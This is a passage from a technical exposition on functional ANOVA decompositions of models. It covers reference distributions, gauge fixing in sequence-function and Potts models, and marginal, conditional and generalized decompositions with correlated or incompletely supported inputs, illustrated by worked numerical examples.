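The second and third rows have identical components. Borgonovo and colleagues use the term "core" for a set of distributions that give the same components. For a multilinear function, all distributions with the same means belong to one core. The shares still differ between the two rows because widening the input distributions increases the variance of the product faster than that of the main effects. Two analysts with the same component curves can therefore disagree about whether the interaction is important.

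If the two inputs to AND are independent and each is 1 with probability p, the interaction's share of the variance is (1 − p)/(1 + p). That share is 82% when p = 0.1, 33% when p = 0.5 and 5% when p = 0.9, so AND looks like mostly interaction when its inputs are rarely 1 and almost additive when they are usually 1.

### Several plausible distributions

Often nobody knows the right distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues mention that, within ten years, researchers had assigned nineteen distributions to climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles). They also cite a robustness study of a simulation model called WARM, where uncertainty about the distribution changed, in 22% of cases, which inputs were most important.

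In their worked example, they decompose the earlier sine test function under three candidate distributions. The function is sin(x1)·(1 + b·x3⁴) + a·sin²(x2), with a = 7 and b = 0.1.

| Distribution of each input | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x3 together | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −π to π | 31% | 44% | 0% | 24% | 13.84 |
| Standard normal | 10% | 84% | 0% | 6% | 7.05 |
| Uniform from 0 to π | 8% | 59% | 26% | 6% | 10.32 |

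The input x2 has the largest share under every distribution, but the order of x1 and x3 reverses. Under the first distribution, someone choosing whether to measure x1 or x3 more accurately would pick x1. Under the last, x3's main effect has over three times the variance of x1's.

An analyst can report all three decompositions, or weight the candidates and average the components. The averaged components still add up to f, because each of the three sets does. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the total variance is then the average of the separate variance splits plus a term for how much the mean output differs between the candidates. With equal weights, the total is 11.44, of which 1.03 comes from the differences in the mean and is not attributed to any input.

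Weighting can also make the averaged components lose their orthogonality. If both inputs tend to be high under one candidate and low under another, pooling the candidates makes the inputs correlated, even though they are independent within each one. Separate decompositions seem preferable when the candidates describe different places or dates, since readers can look up the one that applies to them. Weights make more sense when there is one true distribution and the analyst has good reason to think some candidates are more likely than others.

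### Gauge fixing in sequence models

Biologists who model DNA, RNA and proteins face the same problem and describe it in terms borrowed from physics. Their models' inputs are the positions in a sequence, and each input's value is a letter, such as one of the 20 amino acids. A model has a constant, a parameter for each letter at each position and often a parameter for each pair of letters at each pair of positions. A gauge freedom is a change to these parameters that alters no prediction. Fixing the gauge means imposing constraints that leave only one set of parameters for any given set of predictions.

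Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, give the smallest example, a one-letter sequence with activity 0 for A and 2 for B. The constant and the parameters for A and B can be z, −z and 2 − z for any number z. Requiring the letter parameters to sum to zero gives 1, −1 and 1, so the constant is the average activity. Making A the reference gives 0, 0 and 2.

Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, count the freedoms in a model with pairwise interactions. Each position contributes one, and each pair of positions contributes 2α − 1, where α is the size of the alphabet. This gives 2 + 3 = 5 freedoms for two binary inputs, which matches the earlier count of free directions, and 4 + 6 × 39 = 238 for four positions with 20 possible amino acids at each. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the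 interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, trace these freedoms to a symmetry of sequence space under permutations of the letters at any position.

Posfai, Zhou and colleagues also derive a family of gauges that includes the common ones. In a hierarchical gauge, as they call it, the analyst chooses a probability for each letter at each position, independently across positions, and the parameters are the components of the functional ANOVA under that distribution. Equal probabilities give the zero-sum gauge, also called the Ising gauge. Moving all the probability towards one sequence gives, in the limit, the wild-type gauge (named for the form found in nature), which is the baseline decomposition at that sequence. A baseline is therefore the extreme case of a distribution, and references can vary continuously between a single point and a uniform average.

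The gauge matters most when researchers read the strength of an interaction from its parameters. Protein researchers do this with Potts models, in which the log-probability of a sequence is, up to a constant, a sum of "fields" for single positions and "couplings" for pairs. A strong coupling suggests that the two positions touch in the folded protein. The usual measure of strength is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a coupling table. *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (Rizzato, Coucke and colleagues, 2019) warns that changing the gauge changes this norm, although every probability stays the same.

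The choice of reference can greatly change the norm of a coupling table. Take two pairs of positions, each with a 20-by-20 coupling table that is zero except for a single 1. In the first table the 1 is at the wild-type letters, and in the second it is at two other letters. The wild-type gauge takes each entry, subtracts the entry in the same row at the wild-type column and the entry in the same column at the wild-type row, and adds back the entry where both letters are wild type. In the first table, this replaces the single 1 with a 1 in each of the 361 cells where both letters differ from the wild type, so the norm is 19. The second table is unchanged, with a norm of 1. In the zero-sum gauge, which subtracts row and column means and adds back the overall mean, both norms are 0.95.

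For predicting contacts, the zero-sum gauge is clearly the better choice, since these two pairs differ only in which letters are the wild type. *Inferring interaction partners from protein sequences* (2016) gives the more general reason that this gauge minimizes the Frobenius norm, so the couplings contain nothing that the fields could account for. *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013) applies the same minimum-norm principle to DNA binding sites. Comparing two fitted models requires at least that both be in the same gauge. *PHASE* (2026), a method for modelling ensembles of protein structures, converts its Potts models to the zero-sum gauge for this purpose, as does *Boltzmann Machine Learning with a Parallel, Persistent Markov chain Monte Carlo method* (2026). Rizzato and colleagues instead compare theirs in the consensus gauge, which uses the most frequent letter at each position as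 the reference.

Fitting software can also choose a gauge without anyone noticing. Many programs add an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues show that a penalty that weights all parameters equally produces a "Euclidean" gauge, which differs from both the zero-sum and the wild-type gauge. Consider a model of two binary positions that returns 1 for every sequence. In the Euclidean gauge, its constant is 4/9, the parameter for each letter is 2/9, and the parameter for each pair of letters is 1/9. The nonzero pair parameters suggest interactions, even though the model's output never changes. Martí-Gómez and colleagues therefore treat gauge fixing as a separate step after fitting.

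A disagreement about proteins shows how easily a choice of reference can be mistaken for a finding. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that most studies overestimate epistasis, the biologists' term for interaction, partly because they measure effects relative to one reference sequence. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that when each position has two possible letters, least-squares fits with and without a reference sequence predict exactly the same activities, and a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. One of their examples is the AND function, whose coefficients, as described earlier, depend on whether the inputs are coded as 0/1 or −1/+1.

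Dupic and colleagues seem right about the fits, which matched in their own data and in simulations at every noise level they tried. But they agree with Park, Metzger and Thornton that using a reference is unreliable when a researcher computes each coefficient by subtracting a few individual measurements. The noise in those measurements then carries over into the coefficient. Least squares avoids this by using many sequences to estimate every coefficient, whichever reference the researcher then uses to report the result.

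### When each reference is defensible

A baseline is a good choice when it represents a case that someone wants to compare against. Geneticists who ask what a mutation does to the natural protein can use the wild type. A rejected loan applicant might want a comparison with a typical approved applicant. A row of zeros is a poor baseline unless zero means something for every input, such as "no drug given". Results from any single baseline apply mainly to inputs near it. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* criticizes studies built on one reference sequence because their estimates are accurate for similar proteins but poor for others.

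A baseline for comparing models should not depend on the model. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues describe a "maximum gauge", used in a few studies, that measures effects relative to the sequence the model scores highest. Two models may then have different baselines, so subtracting their parameters mixes differences between the models with differences between the baselines.

For questions about a model in use, the natural reference is the population it will be applied to. The variance shares then describe how predictions vary among real applicants or patients. The training data may be a poor substitute if, for example, a hospital trained the model on intensive-care patients and now uses it for all its patients. The components can also change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same, so a report that compares two years should use the same reference for both.

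A uniform distribution suits designed experiments and simulation codes, where the analyst controls the inputs and no population exists. For continuous inputs, it is not fully neutral because the analyst must choose a range and a scale. In the running function, a range from 0 to 1 gives a slope of 2, and a range from 0 to 2 gives a slope of 3. A uniform distribution over income is also quite different from one over the logarithm of income.

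Uniform averages can also describe cases of little interest. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues fitted a pairwise model to measurements of nearly all 160,000 variants at four positions in GB1, a small protein that binds antibodies. The output is the base-2 logarithm of a variant's enrichment, a measure of how well it binds. In the zero-sum gauge, the constant is −4.68, while the wild type scores −0.21, so the average variant is depleted about 20-fold relative to the wild type. Single-position terms account for 2.32 of the 4.47 difference, and pairwise terms account for the other 2.15. This decomposition reasonably describes how the wild type differs from a random sequence, but it is a poor guide to mutations in a working protein because most of the variants in the average hardly work.

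The same researchers then averaged only over regions where binding is strong. In one region, position 41 holds leucine or phenylalanine and position 54 holds glycine. Changing position 41 to any other letter lowers binding by 3.39 on average, and changing position 54 lowers it by 3.75. The interaction between the two changes averages +2.85 because the first change already destroys most of the binding, leaving little for the second to remove. When the researchers kept only the constant and main effects, the version made for a region predicted the full model's output within that region far better than the version made from the uniform average.

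Freezing some inputs and averaging over the rest is often a sensible compromise. Martí-Gómez and colleagues studied the short stretch of bacterial RNA that a ribosome binds before it starts making a protein. They froze the five letters of the binding motif AGGAG at each of five places in a nine-letter region and averaged over the other four letters. The constant is the average activity with the motif in that place. It was highest when the motif began 12 or 11 letters before the start of the gene and much lower at 9. Mutations within the motif had similar effects in all five places, though the effects were smaller at the two ends of the range. Each of the five sets of parameters describes how activity changes around a different working version of the sequence.

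## Decomposing a model whose inputs are correlated

The functional ANOVA averages a model's output over the inputs that a component leaves out. If age and income are independent, incomes have the same distribution at every age, so averaging over everyone's income gives the same result as averaging over the incomes of people of a given age. If older people earn more, the two averages can differ. Averaging over everyone gives the marginal decomposition, and averaging over people of the same age gives the conditional decomposition. With correlated inputs, neither guarantees that an interaction contains only what smaller sets of inputs cannot express. The generalized functional ANOVA imposes that property directly. All three agree when the inputs are independent, but correlation can make them assign different main effects and interactions to the same model on the same data.

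### Averaging over everyone or over similar cases

For a set S of inputs, let v_S(x_S) be the model's average output when only the values in S are known. The two averages are

marginal: v_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)]

conditional: v_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here E is an average over the data distribution, capital letters stand for random inputs, and X_−S contains the inputs outside S. The marginal average keeps the correlations among the inputs in X_−S but ignores their correlation with the inputs in S. The conditional average uses only cases where X_S = x_S. For both averages, the components come from the same alternating sum as before, with v_T in place of P_−T f.

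Many authors call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. The partial dependence plot of an input shows the constant plus that input's marginal main effect. The marginal decomposition is the average of the baseline decompositions found by taking each case in the data as the baseline in turn. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a linear model, the marginal decomposition equals the baseline decomposition at the mean, even when the inputs are correlated.

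Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, study the running example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where the two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.3. They look at the point (1, −0.7), where f = −1.1. The average of X1·X2 is ρ, so the constant term is 2ρ = 0.6 in both decompositions.

Averaging the model over X2, whose mean is 0, with x1 held fixed gives x1. Subtracting the constant leaves the marginal main effect of x1, which is x1 − 0.6. The main effect of x2 is likewise x2 − 0.6, and the interaction is the remainder, 2·x1·x2 + 0.6. At the chosen point, the constant, the main effects of x1 and x2, and the interaction are 0.6, 0.4, −1.3 and −0.8, which add up to −1.1.

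The marginal main effects now average −0.6 each instead of zero. The constant is computed from observed pairs of inputs, whose product averages 0.3, while the curve for x1 combines each x1 with every x2 in the data, so the product averages zero. The interaction averages +1.2, which offsets the two main effects. The curve for x1 still has slope 1, so only its height has changed.

For the conditional main effect, assume also that the inputs are jointly normal. Given x1, X2 then has mean ρ·x1, and the average output is x1 + ρ·x1 + 2ρ·x1². Subtracting the constant gives

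f1(x1) = (1 + ρ)·x1 + 2ρ·(x1² − 1) = 1.3·x1 + 0.6·(x1² − 1).

The main effect of x2 has the same form. The components at (1, −0.7) are 0.6, 1.3, −1.216 and −1.784, which again add up to −1.1.

### An interaction in a linear model

The conditional decomposition can report an interaction in a model that has none. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show this with the linear function β1·x1 + β2·x2 and two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ. Knowing x1 shifts the expected value of X2 to ρ·x1, and the reverse holds for x2, so the components are

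f1 = (β1 + β2·ρ)·x1

f2 = (β2 + β1·ρ)·x2

f12 = −β2·ρ·x1 − β1·ρ·x2.

Each main effect includes part of the other input's effect. The two main effects together count that part twice, and f12 subtracts the excess. It is a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, so its mixed difference is zero everywhere, and it is an interaction only in name. (Owen and Prieur call the formula behind this example the "Stone-Hooker ANOVA", but the constraint associated with Stone and Hooker gives the generalized decomposition, which has no interaction here.)

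Setting β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 makes the model ignore x2. With ρ = 0.3, the conditional decomposition still gives x2 a main effect of 0.3·x2, along with an interaction of −0.3·x2 that cancels it. An analyst who plotted only the main effects would conclude that the model uses x2.

The component variances do not sum to the output variance either. With β1 = β2 = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the output has variance 2.6, but the two main effects have variance 1.69 each and the interaction has variance 0.23, for a total of 3.61.

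The components can also change when only the correlation changes. In a second population with the same distribution of each input but a correlation of −0.3, the conditional main effects of the same model, x1 + x2, have slope 0.7 instead of 1.3. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns of attribution errors when analysts use such decompositions to explain why two populations have different outcomes.

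### Requiring interactions to be pure

The generalized functional ANOVA rules out such interactions by definition. Its components add up to f and satisfy

E[f_S(X_S) · g(X_T)] = 0

for every strict subset T of S and every function g of the inputs in T. This condition is hierarchical orthogonality. It makes f12 uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone, and it makes each main effect average zero. It does not require f1 and f2 to be uncorrelated with each other. With correlated inputs they generally aren't, as the linear example shows. Its generalized main effects are β1·x1 and β2·x2, which have correlation 0.3 if both coefficients are positive.

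The interaction term must be uncorrelated with every function of a single input, not only with the inputs themselves. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) decomposes x1 + x2 + x1·x2 for correlated inputs with mean zero and gives x1·x2 minus its mean as the interaction. That term is uncorrelated with x1 and x2 but correlated with x1², so it does not meet this condition.

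For two inputs, hierarchical orthogonality leads to a pair of equations. The interaction must average zero at every value of x1, so averaging f over the cases with a given x1 leaves

f1(x1) + E[f2(X2) | X1 = x1] = E[f(X) | X1 = x1] − f0,

and the same equation holds with the inputs swapped. The right-hand side is the conditional main effect of x1. The conditional main effect is therefore the generalized one plus whatever x1 reveals about the main effect of x2.

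For the running function, the right-hand side is (1 + ρ)·x1 + 2ρ·(x1² − 1). This suggests trying

f1 = a·x1 + c·(x1² − 1) and f2 = a·x2 + c·(x2² − 1).

Given x1, the average of X2 is ρ·x1 and the average of X2² − 1 is ρ²·(x1² − 1). Matching the two kinds of term gives a·(1 + ρ) = 1 + ρ and c·(1 + ρ²) = 2ρ. So a = 1, c = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), and

f1(x1) = x1 + [2ρ/(1 + ρ²)]·(x1² − 1),

where the bracket is about 0.55 for ρ = 0.3. The interaction is what remains:

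f12 = 2·x1·x2 − 2ρ − [2ρ/(1 + ρ²)]·(x1² + x2² − 2).

The table compares these results with the baseline decomposition at (0, 0).

| Decomposition | Main effect of x1 as a function | Constant | x1 at 1 | x2 at −0.7 | Interaction at (1, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | x1 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Marginal | x1 − 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Conditional | 1.3·x1 + 0.6·(x1² − 1) | 0.6 | 1.3 | −1.216 | −1.784 |
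| Generalized | x1 + 0.55·(x1² − 1) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.981 | −1.719 |

Each row sums to −1.1. The baseline and generalized main effects of x1 agree here only because x1² − 1 is zero at x1 = 1. At x1 = 2 the baseline main effect is 2, while the marginal, conditional and generalized effects are 1.4, 4.4 and 3.65.

The curvature in the generalized main effect comes from the correlation. When x1 is far from zero, x2 tends to be on the same side of zero, so the product x1·x2 tends to be large and positive. A sum of squares can approximate part of that pattern, and the constraint assigns that part to the main effects. With two inputs, the constant and generalized main effects add up to the purely additive function closest to f in average squared error over the data distribution, so these curves would suit someone who wanted to replace the model with a GAM.

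### AND with correlated inputs

The Boolean AND shows the same differences in a smaller table. Suppose again that a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job (x1 = 1) and a clean credit record (x2 = 1), but this time 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the job, and 10% have only the clean record.

| Decomposition | Constant | Main effect of x1 (at 0, at 1) | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
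|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | −0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.1, 0.4 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | −0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2 |
| Generalized | 0.4 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.1, −0.4, −0.4, 0.1 |

x1 and x2 have the same main effect. In the conditional row, having a job raises the output by 0.8, because the lender approves 80% of applicants who have a job and none of those who don't. Part of this increase is due to people with jobs more often having clean records. In the marginal row, the increase is 0.5, the share of all applicants with a clean record. The generalized row also gives 0.5, but the two match because the example is symmetric.

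The generalized interaction has the same signs as the earlier XOR-type table, and its size in each cell is inversely proportional to the cell's probability. The values in the cells with probability 0.1 are therefore four times the size of those in the cells with probability 0.4. Multiplying each value by its cell's probability gives 0.04 or −0.04, and these products sum to zero in every row and column.

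### When the generalized decomposition exists

The marginal and conditional formulas require only that the averages in them exist. The generalized decomposition is defined by a constraint, so it needs a proof that exactly one set of components satisfies that constraint. For example, if x2 always equalled x1, the function x1 could be a main effect of either input, and both choices would satisfy the constraint.

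According to Ferrere and colleagues, Stone showed in 1994 that the components are essentially unique when the inputs have a suitably bounded density. Hooker's optimization version minimizes the average squared distance between f and the sum of the components, subject to the constraint.

Chastaing and colleagues relaxed the condition on the density. Split the inputs into any two groups, S and the rest, and let p_S and p_−S be the groups' own densities. The joint density p must satisfy

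p(x) ≥ M · p_S(x_S) · p_−S(x_−S)

for some constant M > 0 that works for every split and every x. With two continuous inputs, this means that the population is a mixture in which at least a share M of the cases have independent inputs. The condition fails if some combination of values never occurs although each value occurs on its own.

Owen and Prieur point out that the condition also fails for correlated normal inputs. With ρ = 0.3, the joint density at (3, −3) is only about 2% of the product of the separate densities, and further out the ratio falls towards zero. They call this restriction "very problematic", since correlated normal inputs are among the most commonly assumed in practice.

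Later work answers much of that objection. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition exists and is unique under two weaker conditions, provided that the output has finite variance. The first is that any two groups of inputs share no information beyond the inputs they have in common, which rules out one input being an exact function of another. The second limits how strongly groups of inputs can depend on each other. For two inputs, the correlation between any function of x1 and any function of x2 must stay below some bound smaller than 1. For two normal inputs, the largest such correlation is |ρ|, so the generalized row of the table is the only solution whenever |ρ| < 1.

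Il Idrissi and colleagues also prove that the conditional formula gives this decomposition for every function only when the inputs are independent. They note that the decomposition's uniqueness depends on choosing to require hierarchical orthogonality, and that a different requirement could lead to another unique decomposition.

### An explicit basis for the components

Until 2026, proofs of existence for continuous inputs did not give a formula for all the functions that can serve as, say, the interaction of x1 and x2. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues supply one for inputs between −1 and 1 whose joint density is bounded above and away from zero. Their building blocks for a set S are, up to a constant factor,

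ξ_S(x) = [product of φ_m(x_j) over the inputs j in S] / p_S(x_S),

where φ_m is the Legendre polynomial of degree m and each input in S can have its own degree, from 1 upwards. These polynomials average zero over the interval from −1 to 1.

Dividing by the density makes the blocks satisfy the constraint. The average of ξ_S times a function g of fewer inputs is the integral of their product weighted by p_S. The density cancels, leaving an integral of the polynomials times g. At least one input in S does not appear in g, and the integral over that input is zero because its polynomial averages zero. The inverse weighting in the AND table works the same way with two values per input, and the researchers had already used it in their earlier paper on categorical inputs.

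Their main theorem shows that these blocks are also sufficient. For any function with finite variance, the component f_S is a unique, usually infinite, combination of the blocks for S. They also prove that the blocks form a Riesz basis, which guarantees that a small change in the function produces only a small change in the coefficients. An analyst can therefore find the components by estimating coefficients instead of solving a constrained optimization problem.

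The theorem does not cover the normal example because a normal density has no positive lower bound. It would apply if the analyst cut off the tails and rescaled the inputs. Strong correlation can still make the coefficients hard to estimate, because the constants that control stability depend on the density.

### What happens to the variance

The generalized components can be correlated with each other, so their variances need not add up to the variance of f, as they do in the functional ANOVA for independent inputs. Chastaing and colleagues define each component's share as its variance plus its covariances with the other components, divided by the variance of f. These shares add up to 1.

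For the running function with ρ = 0.3, the output variance is 6.96. Each main effect receives 28% of it, of which 23 points come from its own variance and 5 from its covariance with the other main effect. The interaction receives the remaining 44%.

A share can be negative, however. For x1 + 3·x2 with standard normal inputs and a correlation of −0.5, the output has variance 7. The first main effect has variance 1 and covariance −1.5 with the second, so x1's share is −7% and x2's is 107%. Owen and Prieur object that an input the model ignores would receive zero and so rank above x1, which the model does use. That is a good reason not to rank inputs by these shares, but it does not affect the components themselves. Il Idrissi and colleagues report the variance and covariance parts separately, which at least shows why a total is negative.

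The generalized interaction also depends heavily on the correlation. In the next table, only ρ changes; the function and each input's distribution stay the same. Each figure is the interaction's own variance divided by the output's variance.

| Correlation | Marginal interaction | Generalized interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.7% |

At a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 are usually so close that 2·x1·x2 is nearly x1² + x2². The generalized decomposition puts almost all of the product into the main effects, because two separate curves predict the output almost perfectly for this population. But the effect of changing x1 alone still depends on x2 as much as before. An engineer who can adjust one input without the other needs to know about the interaction, even though it contributes almost nothing to predictions for existing cases.

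### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have debated marginal versus conditional averages mainly for Shapley values, but the same arguments apply to the components. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, gave the dispute its usual name.

The argument for the marginal average is that it describes the function, so an input that the model ignores gets no main effect and no interaction. Hiabu and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues (2020) for the criticism that the conditional average can credit an ignored input with the effect of a correlated one. The marginal average also has a causal interpretation as the average output when someone sets the inputs in S to chosen values and the other inputs keep their usual distribution.

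Hiabu and colleagues use this to remove a protected feature's influence from a model. Suppose the protected feature, x1, affects x2, and both affect the output. In the running example, deleting every marginal component that contains x1 leaves x2. Deleting the conditional components that contain x1 leaves 1.3·x2 + 0.6·x2², which is the best prediction of the original output from x2. This result uses x2 partly as a proxy for x1, which the auditor wanted to prevent. Deleting the generalized components that contain x1 leaves x2 + 0.55·x2² + 0.05, which does not fully remove the proxy either.

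The main objection to the marginal average is that it evaluates the model on unlikely inputs. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) notes that this can make the resulting plots inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. The size of this problem depends on the correlation. If ρ = 0.9, x2 lies between about 0.95 and 2.65 in 95% of real cases with x1 = 2, but about five in six of the x2 values used in the marginal average lie outside this range. If ρ = 0.3 and x1 = 1, only about 7% lie outside the corresponding range.

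Hiabu and colleagues accept this objection. They note that two models can agree wherever there are data and still get different marginal explanations, and that Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this to hide a model's reliance on protected features. They reply that an explanation confined to the data has to depend on the correlations among the inputs, so it no longer describes the model alone. They recommend showing all the interactions instead of combining them into one number per input. This prevents main effects and interactions from cancelling unnoticed, but it does not make the model's output on unlikely inputs more trustworthy.

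The best argument for the conditional average concerns inputs that carry the same information. Owen and Prieur, whose importance measure uses conditional averages, consider 10⁶·x1 + x2 when x1 always equals 10⁶·x2. The coefficient and variance of x1 are far larger, but they find it reasonable that their measure gives the two inputs equal importance, because either input alone determines the output. If x1 instead always equals x2, the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 make the same prediction for every real case. The conditional decomposition gives all three the same components, while the marginal one assigns the effect to x1, x2 or both, depending on how the model is written. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome may well prefer the conditional answer.

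To use the conditional average, the analyst also has to estimate the distribution of some inputs given others, which is difficult, as Herbinger and colleagues point out. With many inputs, few cases may have even approximately the same values for the inputs in S.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the marginal and conditional averages should depend on the application. This seems right for main effects. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses postcode should use the marginal average, while someone asking how predictions differ between postcodes should use the conditional one. The conclusion seems less convincing for interactions, because the conditional formula can return an interaction even for a linear model. A nonzero conditional f12 is therefore not evidence that two inputs interact.

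Marginal interactions have a milder version of this problem. *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) decomposes x1·x2·x3 with X1 = U, X2 = U + V and X3 = W, where U, V and W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The product X1·X2 averages 1, so the marginal main effect of x3 is x3. But if x1 is also held fixed, X2 averages 0, and so does the output. The interaction of x1 and x3 must then be −x3 to cancel the main effect, even though −x3 depends on only one input. The marginal formula can therefore mix main effects into the interaction terms when there is a real interaction, but unlike the conditional formula, it never gives a nonzero interaction between inputs whose effects simply add up.

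The argument for the generalized decomposition is that hierarchical orthogonality extends Lengerich and colleagues' parsimony principle to correlated inputs. It also assigns no effect to inputs that the model ignores. If f depends only on x1, its components as a function of x1 alone already satisfy the constraint, so by uniqueness all other components are zero.

Where the generalized decomposition is unique, it recovers the main effects of an additive function such as x1 + x2. The two centred main effects add up to the function without an interaction and satisfy the constraint, so they are the only solution. Iwasawa and Matsumori claim that the decomposition can fail to recover these effects, but this could happen only where the decomposition is not unique.

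The decomposition that Iwasawa and Matsumori discuss most, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages slopes instead of outputs. For x1, it averages the slope of f in x1 among cases with the same x1, then adds up these averages along the x1 axis. In the running function the slope is 1 + 2·x2, and its average at a given x1 is 1 + 0.6·x1, so the centred main effect is x1 + 0.3·(x1² − 1). At (1, −0.7), the constant is 0.6, the main effects of x1 and x2 are 1 and −0.853, and the interaction is −1.847.

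ALE stays close to the data and recovers the main effects of an additive model. Among cases with x1 = −2, a small increase in x1 lowers the output at an average rate of 0.2 per unit. The ALE curve has this slope at that point, while the generalized main effect falls at a rate of 1.2. ALE is therefore better for describing how the output responds to small changes in an input, but the generalized main effect is better for building an additive approximation to the model.

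## Checking whether the data cover the input combinations

In the lender example, correlation made two of the four input combinations rare, but all four occurred. Most real datasets leave many combinations empty. In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues analyse a mushroom dataset whose 22 inputs allow about 100 trillion combinations, of which at most 8,124 appear. The support is the set of combinations with positive probability. If it includes every combination, the generalized functional ANOVA of a model with categorical inputs is unique. If some are missing, the data may not determine an interaction, the split between two main effects, or whether an effect is a main effect or an interaction.

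### One empty cell

Full support is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Suppose that no applicant has both a steady job and a clean record, while the other three combinations occur. Then AND is 0 for every applicant, OR equals XOR, and the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 equals x1 + x2. A constant and two main effects can reproduce any three outputs, so the generalized decomposition has no interaction for any function on this support. Its main effects are still unique because this support meets the weaker conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues.

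But a zero interaction is weak evidence about the inputs themselves, because calculating the mixed difference requires all four outputs and no applicant provides the fourth. The data are equally compatible with the two inputs reinforcing each other or cancelling each other out.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Now suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal, and that (0,0) and (1,1) are equally likely. The running function returns 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. The interaction must average zero at each value of x1, and each value has only one case, so the interaction is zero in both. The main effects can be

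f1 = 4t·(x1 − ½) and f2 = 4(1 − t)·(x2 − ½)

for any number t. With t = 1, x1 gets the whole effect, and with t = ½ the inputs share it equally. With t = 2, x1 has a slope of 8 and x2 a slope of −4. All these choices satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, so even the sign of an effect is arbitrary.

For two inputs with more categories, the analyst can use a graph to check whether the main effects are unique. The graph has a dot for each value of each input, and a line joins two dots if that combination occurs in the data. If the lines connect all the dots, the main effects are unique. If the graph has separate pieces, the analyst can raise f1 and lower f2 by the same amount within one piece, and make an offsetting change in another to keep the averages at zero. For example, this happens if two hospitals use entirely different scanners. The analyst then cannot separate a model's hospital effect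 from the average effect of each hospital's scanners.

### An interaction that is also a main effect

With three inputs, the order of an effect can be undetermined too. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coins, and let x3 always equal x1 XOR x2. Only four of the eight combinations occur, and on those four the function x3 has two valid decompositions. Apart from the constant ½, it can be a main effect,

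x3 − ½,

or an interaction,

−2·(x1 − ½)·(x2 − ½).

The interaction averages zero at each value of x1 and at each value of x2, as the constraint requires. Any weighted average of the two versions is also valid.

The same exchange removes the interaction from the running example.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
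| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every function is additive on this support, since a constant and three main effects can match any four outputs. The two formulas in the table are still different functions, because at (1,1,1), which never occurs, the first gives 4 and the second gives 3.

Neither a correlation matrix nor two-way tables reveal this failure, because any two of the three inputs are independent and all four combinations of each pair occur. The conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues exclude this case and the case of two equal inputs, because in both some inputs are exact functions of others.

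### The categorical formula and its rank condition

Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit set of building blocks for categorical inputs. For a set S of inputs, choose for each input j in S a category z_j other than its last one. The corresponding function is

φ(x) = [product over j in S of (1{x_j = z_j} − 1{x_j = last category})] / p_S(x_S),

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and p_S is the probability of the values in S. The empty set contributes the constant 1. Counting all sets and all choices of categories, there are as many functions as cells in the full table.

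Any model on the support is a weighted sum of these functions, and the weights c solve the linear system

Γc = μ.

Each entry of Γ is the average product of two of the functions, and each entry of μ is the average product of one function with f. The system always has a solution. The rank of Γ equals the number of occupied cells, so the weights are unique only if every cell is occupied.

Take the table with one empty cell, and let (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) be equally likely. At these three points, the four functions are

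φ0 = (1, 1, 1), φ1 = (1.5, 1.5, −3), φ2 = (1.5, −3, 1.5), φ12 = (3, −3, −3).

The last function, φ12, is redundant because it equals −φ0 + (4/3)·(φ1 + φ2). It also averages −1 instead of zero, so it isn't a valid interaction. Ferrere and colleagues state that their functions satisfy hierarchical orthogonality on any support, but their proof sums over combinations as if all of them occurred. The statement is correct with full support.

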